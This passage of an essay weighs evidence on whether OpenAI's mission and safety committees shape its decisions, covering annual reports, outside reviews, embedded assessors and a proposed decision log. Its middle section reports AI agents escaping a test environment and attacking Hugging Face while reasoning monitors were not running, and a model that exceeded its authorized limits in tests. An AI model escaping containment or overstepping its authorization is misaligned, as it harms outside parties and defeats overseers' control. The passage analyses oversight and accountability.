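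Now suppose the observer sees a company give up a lot of money for its mission. If 40 of the companies that serve their mission ever do this, and only 10 of the others do, then 40 of the 50 companies that do it serve their mission. The observer should raise their estimate of the probability that this company serves its mission from 50 per cent to 80 per cent.

This is an application of Bayes' rule. When the starting odds are even, the rule reduces to

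probability after the evidence = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the company serves its mission and *b* is the chance of seeing it if the company does not.

In the same invented example, only 20 of the 200 companies fail to publish a favourable report, and five of those 20 serve the mission, so an unfavourable or missing report should lower the observer's estimate to 25 per cent. A self-written report can therefore harm a company's reputation more than help it, and its admissions deserve more attention than its achievements. If the observer never sees a costly decision, the estimate should also fall, but only to 40 per cent, because most companies that serve their mission never make one either. A second favourable report would raise the estimate even less than the first, since the same people would write it for the same reasons.

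The company must also have had no other good reason to make the sacrifice. If customers are leaving or a regulator is about to sue, a company that cares nothing for its mission may take the same expensive step. If 30 such companies would make the sacrifice, rather than 10, the observer should be 57 per cent confident that the committee serves the mission, instead of 80 per cent.

Nobody knows the real figures for OpenAI, so the example cannot give the actual probability that its committee works. But it does explain why it is worth looking for decisions that cost money. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic's listing: "The real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly."

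### The annual mission report

OpenAI Group agreed with both attorneys general to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. Not for Private Gain had found no report by early September, and web searches on 4 December found none published since.

That is weak evidence that OpenAI is late. The company may have published the report under a title that a search would miss, and it could argue that "at least annually" sets no exact date, though that argument will be harder to make if 2027 begins without a report. Until a report appears, outsiders cannot tell whether it will describe the Mission and Strategy Committee. As Not for Private Gain summarises the commitment, it does not require OpenAI to mention any board committee.

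Even a punctual report might be worth little, because OpenAI Group itself writes the report, whose purpose is to demonstrate progress rather than assess it. Ebrahim noted in The Conversation that a public benefit corporation's board decides what to report about the company's benefits and harms. A company that had neglected its mission could list grants, free users and scientific results almost as easily as one that had not. OpenAI would tell readers more by disclosing, for example, that the committee had advised against two partnerships and the board had approved one of them anyway.

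Incomplete disclosure is a realistic worry. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over failures in testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, someone relying on OpenAI's public statements would have known of no more than about a third of the incidents. The allegation is unproven, and the two counts may use different definitions or end on different dates. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), described the company's response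 to the largest incident as "extensive and transparent".

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic published a report of this kind in October 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) opens with a foreword by its president, Daniela Amodei, who writes that the company has made significant progress but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic divides its purpose into five "pillars", which Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page sums up as follows:

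- **The technical problems of AI safety are solved:** developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harms.
- **AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law:** developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulators enforce.
- **AI strengthens democracy and global stability:** democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
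- **AI expands prosperity and human flourishing:** economic growth lets every person pursue a good life.
- **AI's benefits are shared by everyone:** they reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities that AI creates.

All five pillars are outcomes, and most depend heavily on other people. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that Anthropic controls some results directly and needs partners, governments and other organizations for the rest. That is fair, but it makes it hard to hold the company responsible for failure. If democracies lost their lead in AI, Anthropic could truthfully say it was only one of many influences.

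Amodei's examples are more specific. A team working with the International Rescue Committee in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. She also writes that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. An outsider could check these claims with the organizations involved. But they show that Claude is useful, and a company that wanted only revenue would also build a useful product and publicize what customers did with it.

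By the reasoning in the invented example, the report's admissions should count for more. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* quotes one, in which Anthropic concedes that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate defenders and researchers, that the review for verified users can take days or weeks, and that its verification programmes are not available on every plan. This is useful to know, but it is an easy admission for a company that wants to look careful. An admission that Anthropic had released something too early would be more persuasive.

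The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who elect most of Anthropic's directors, have their own closing commentary, starting on page 17. OpenAI could copy this by giving the Mission and Strategy Committee a few pages of the annual mission report to write without management's help. Readers would have little reason to trust the committee's approval at first, since few overseers would criticize their own company in its own publication. They would have more reason to trust it if the committee had previously used those pages to disagree with the company.

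### What outsiders have found

Not for Private Gain's September 2026 review is the most systematic assessment of OpenAI's commitments so far. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong, Ben Rashkovich, Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail rated each commitment in the agreements with the two attorneys general by comparing it with public evidence such as trial testimony, company posts and news reports.

Of 20 commitments, they rated five "compliant", eight "presumed compliant", one partially compliant, one uncertain and two too early to judge. They rated the other three "potentially noncompliant": the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise of staff and resources for the Foundation, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. They found no definite breach. For most of the commitments rated "presumed compliant", they saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm that OpenAI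 had done what it promised.

The review comes from opponents of the restructuring, who still call it "a major loss for the public", but it gives OpenAI credit for the delays Kolter described. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain had also named five indicators to watch, which made it harder to pick only evidence that fit a conclusion later. One was whether OpenAI would provide staff to help the Foundation oversee the company, and ten months later the review still found no public sign that it had. The review's main limit is its reliance on public sources, which contain plenty about OpenAI's conduct and very little about what any board committee does.

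The authors asked OpenAI to cover eight subjects in its first annual mission report:

1. what counts as a "safety and security" decision;
2. how and when the Safety and Security Committee has used its authority;
3. what money, staff and technology that committee has received;
4. how managers told it about safety incidents;
5. how directors who sit on both boards handle their two loyalties;
6. how OpenAI would carry out its stop-and-assist promise;
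7. whether the Foundation's control would survive a stock market listing;
8. how OpenAI Group decides that a director is independent.

The answers would provide evidence at all three levels, but four of the eight requests focus on the Safety and Security Committee and none mentions the Mission and Strategy Committee. That focus makes sense for people worried about dangerous models. In response to a short ninth request, OpenAI could disclose whether the Mission and Strategy Committee still exists, who sits on it, how often it has met and which decisions it saw before managers made them.

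OpenAI Report Card, written a year after the California agreement, covers similar ground in less detail and a harsher tone. It is unclear who wrote it, but it mentions a letter its writers sent to Bonta in May 2026. It compares OpenAI's record with the law and the agreement. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent", and that the company removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams.

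The second verdict rests partly on the closure of four teams in about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and, shortly before the July incident, Preparedness. The closures are a reason for concern, but a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so the number of closures shows little unless we know what happened to the work. The site also states that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee, when the obligation to supply people and resources falls on OpenAI Group. The site's summaries are therefore worth checking against the agreement.

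Better evidence may come from outsiders to whom OpenAI has given access. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. An independent assessor can find a problem that the company would rather not publish. In the invented example, if assessors approved 80 of the companies that serve their mission and only 30 of the others, their approval would raise the chance that a company serves its mission from 50 to 73 per cent, whereas the company's own report would raise it to 53 per cent.

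How close real assessors come to that depends on what they can see. Altman had promised them "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not already approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four are good choices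 and that readers should be glad of the programme, but agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

The assessors will study AI systems, not boards. If they find that OpenAI monitors its models well, that will be evidence of good conduct, but they will not be able to tell whether a committee of the Foundation contributed to it.

### July to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's governance faced its hardest test since the restructuring. In July, AI agents in a security evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Not for Private Gain reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

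There had been warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity with the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. OpenAI had previously stressed the importance of monitoring models it uses internally, but it later acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

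OpenAI's conduct almost certainly fell short of its own statements about monitoring. It is less clear that the company broke the mission-only rule, because staff can misjudge a warning without putting shareholders first. In the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The case for a breach will be much stronger if he proves this and shows that directors shared or tolerated those priorities. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

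A mismatch between OpenAI's actions and its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is easier to establish because it does not depend on motive. OpenAI had written that it would update the framework before any model reached the "critical" level of capability. By early September it had classified a new model, Astra, as critical in cybersecurity, and Not for Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet updated the framework. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, so it acted in the wrong order rather than ignoring its promise.

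OpenAI also paused some training and evaluation as Astra approached the critical level. It announced new safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Pausing is expensive for a company in a race, but OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, which had reported the attack to law enforcement. A developer with no mission might have paused to limit its legal risk, so the pause is closer to the weaker version of the invented example, where the observer ended up at 57 per cent.

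A month later, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. This is somewhat better evidence than the pause, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and it had not yet harmed anyone outside the company. But OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to hold back, since few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions, and investigators were already watching the company.

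These events reveal little about what board committees do or how much influence they have. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee will oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. It has not disclosed whether that committee heard about the warnings in May, June and July. If nobody told its members, the problem was missing information more than poor judgment. The Mission and Strategy Committee was probably not the right body to supervise a security test, so the lack of any sign that it was involved in July does not count against it. The decision to shelve the release affected strategy as well as safety, so the Mission and Strategy Committee might reasonably have discussed it, but nothing public links the committee to that decision.

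California's lawsuit may eventually produce better evidence. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on charity law, so the court need not decide whether OpenAI served its mission. But the complaint names the Foundation as a defendant and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, which gives Bonta's lawyers a reason to ask what the Foundation's directors knew and when. The lawsuit also suggests that California's economic interest in OpenAI has not deterred Bonta from suing it.

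### A record that would show influence

To show that a committee changed a decision, someone has to record what managers wanted before the committee gave its view. Minutes often leave this out because staff draft them after everyone has agreed, when the final plan looks like the only one considered. A short, dated log would be a useful record. The invented entry below returns to the example of an exclusive partnership with a cloud company.

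| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Original proposal | 3 March: managers propose seven years of exclusivity |
| Papers | 5 March: the committee receives the draft terms and a staff paper on who would lose access |
| Advice | 17 March: accept two years at most, with an exemption for universities and public bodies |
| Outcome | 30 March: OpenAI Group signs for three years, with the exemption |
| Dissent | One member opposes any exclusivity |
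| Cost | Managers estimate that the shorter term costs $2 billion in computing power |
| Later check | After a year, staff count the customers that lost access |

This entry contains evidence of all three kinds. The papers arrived in time, the terms moved closer to what the committee advised, and the later check would show whether the change helped anyone. The cost is especially informative because a company would be unlikely to give up $2 billion just to make a committee appear active.

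Managers who expected the committee to shorten every contract could cheat by asking for seven years when they wanted only three, then letting the committee take credit for the reduction. An auditor could catch this by comparing the log with earlier drafts and with messages to the cloud company. Two or three well-documented entries that passed this check would be stronger evidence of influence than a long list of consultations.

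A log for the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra could be even shorter, listing only the planned release date, the test results, the date each committee saw them, and the name of the person who first proposed holding the model back. If managers had decided to hold it back before any director heard about the tests, management would deserve credit for the decision, but the committee would not.

### Can a board reveal this much?

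OpenAI could object that boards need confidentiality. Directors will speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read what they say, and minutes written for publication soon become useless. The papers might also contain trade secrets, personal complaints or details of security weaknesses. Plaintiffs would search anything OpenAI published for admissions.

These are good reasons not to publish discussions, but most of them don't apply to basic facts about the committee. Without quoting anyone, OpenAI could reveal who sits on the committee, how often it met, what kinds of decisions it reviewed and how often the board followed its advice. OpenAI could publish the more sensitive entries after a year or two and let the attorneys general read the full log in the meantime. Kolter gave the number of formal requests for delay in open court without naming the models. If that disclosure did OpenAI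 no serious harm, the company could publish a similar count for the Mission and Strategy Committee.

OpenAI has already accepted a version of this compromise with one of its outside assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold material from them on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. But Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and describes as essential. A mission committee could have the same right. For example, it could tell the public that managers had refused its request for a contract without revealing what the contract said.

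A more difficult objection is that nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the committee. Researchers who study environmental committees can compare hundreds of companies that have one with similar companies that do not, but there is no similar company without such a committee to compare with OpenAI.

Observers cannot be certain how much the committee influences managers' decisions, and they may underestimate or overestimate it. Managers may drop a bad plan because they know the committee would object, so a very effective committee might have few refusals to show. Asking managers to list the options they dropped, and why, would help reveal this influence. Managers may also credit the committee with a decision they would have made anyway. Recording their original proposal would help observers check this.

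If the committee reviewed only contracts above a threshold, such as $1 billion, an analyst could also compare the terms of deals slightly above and slightly below it. If the larger deals regularly had shorter exclusivity periods and more exemptions, the committee would be a plausible cause. OpenAI probably signs too few such contracts for a reliable comparison, and managers might split deals to avoid review. However, a cluster of contracts just under $1 billion would suggest that managers took the committee's review seriously.
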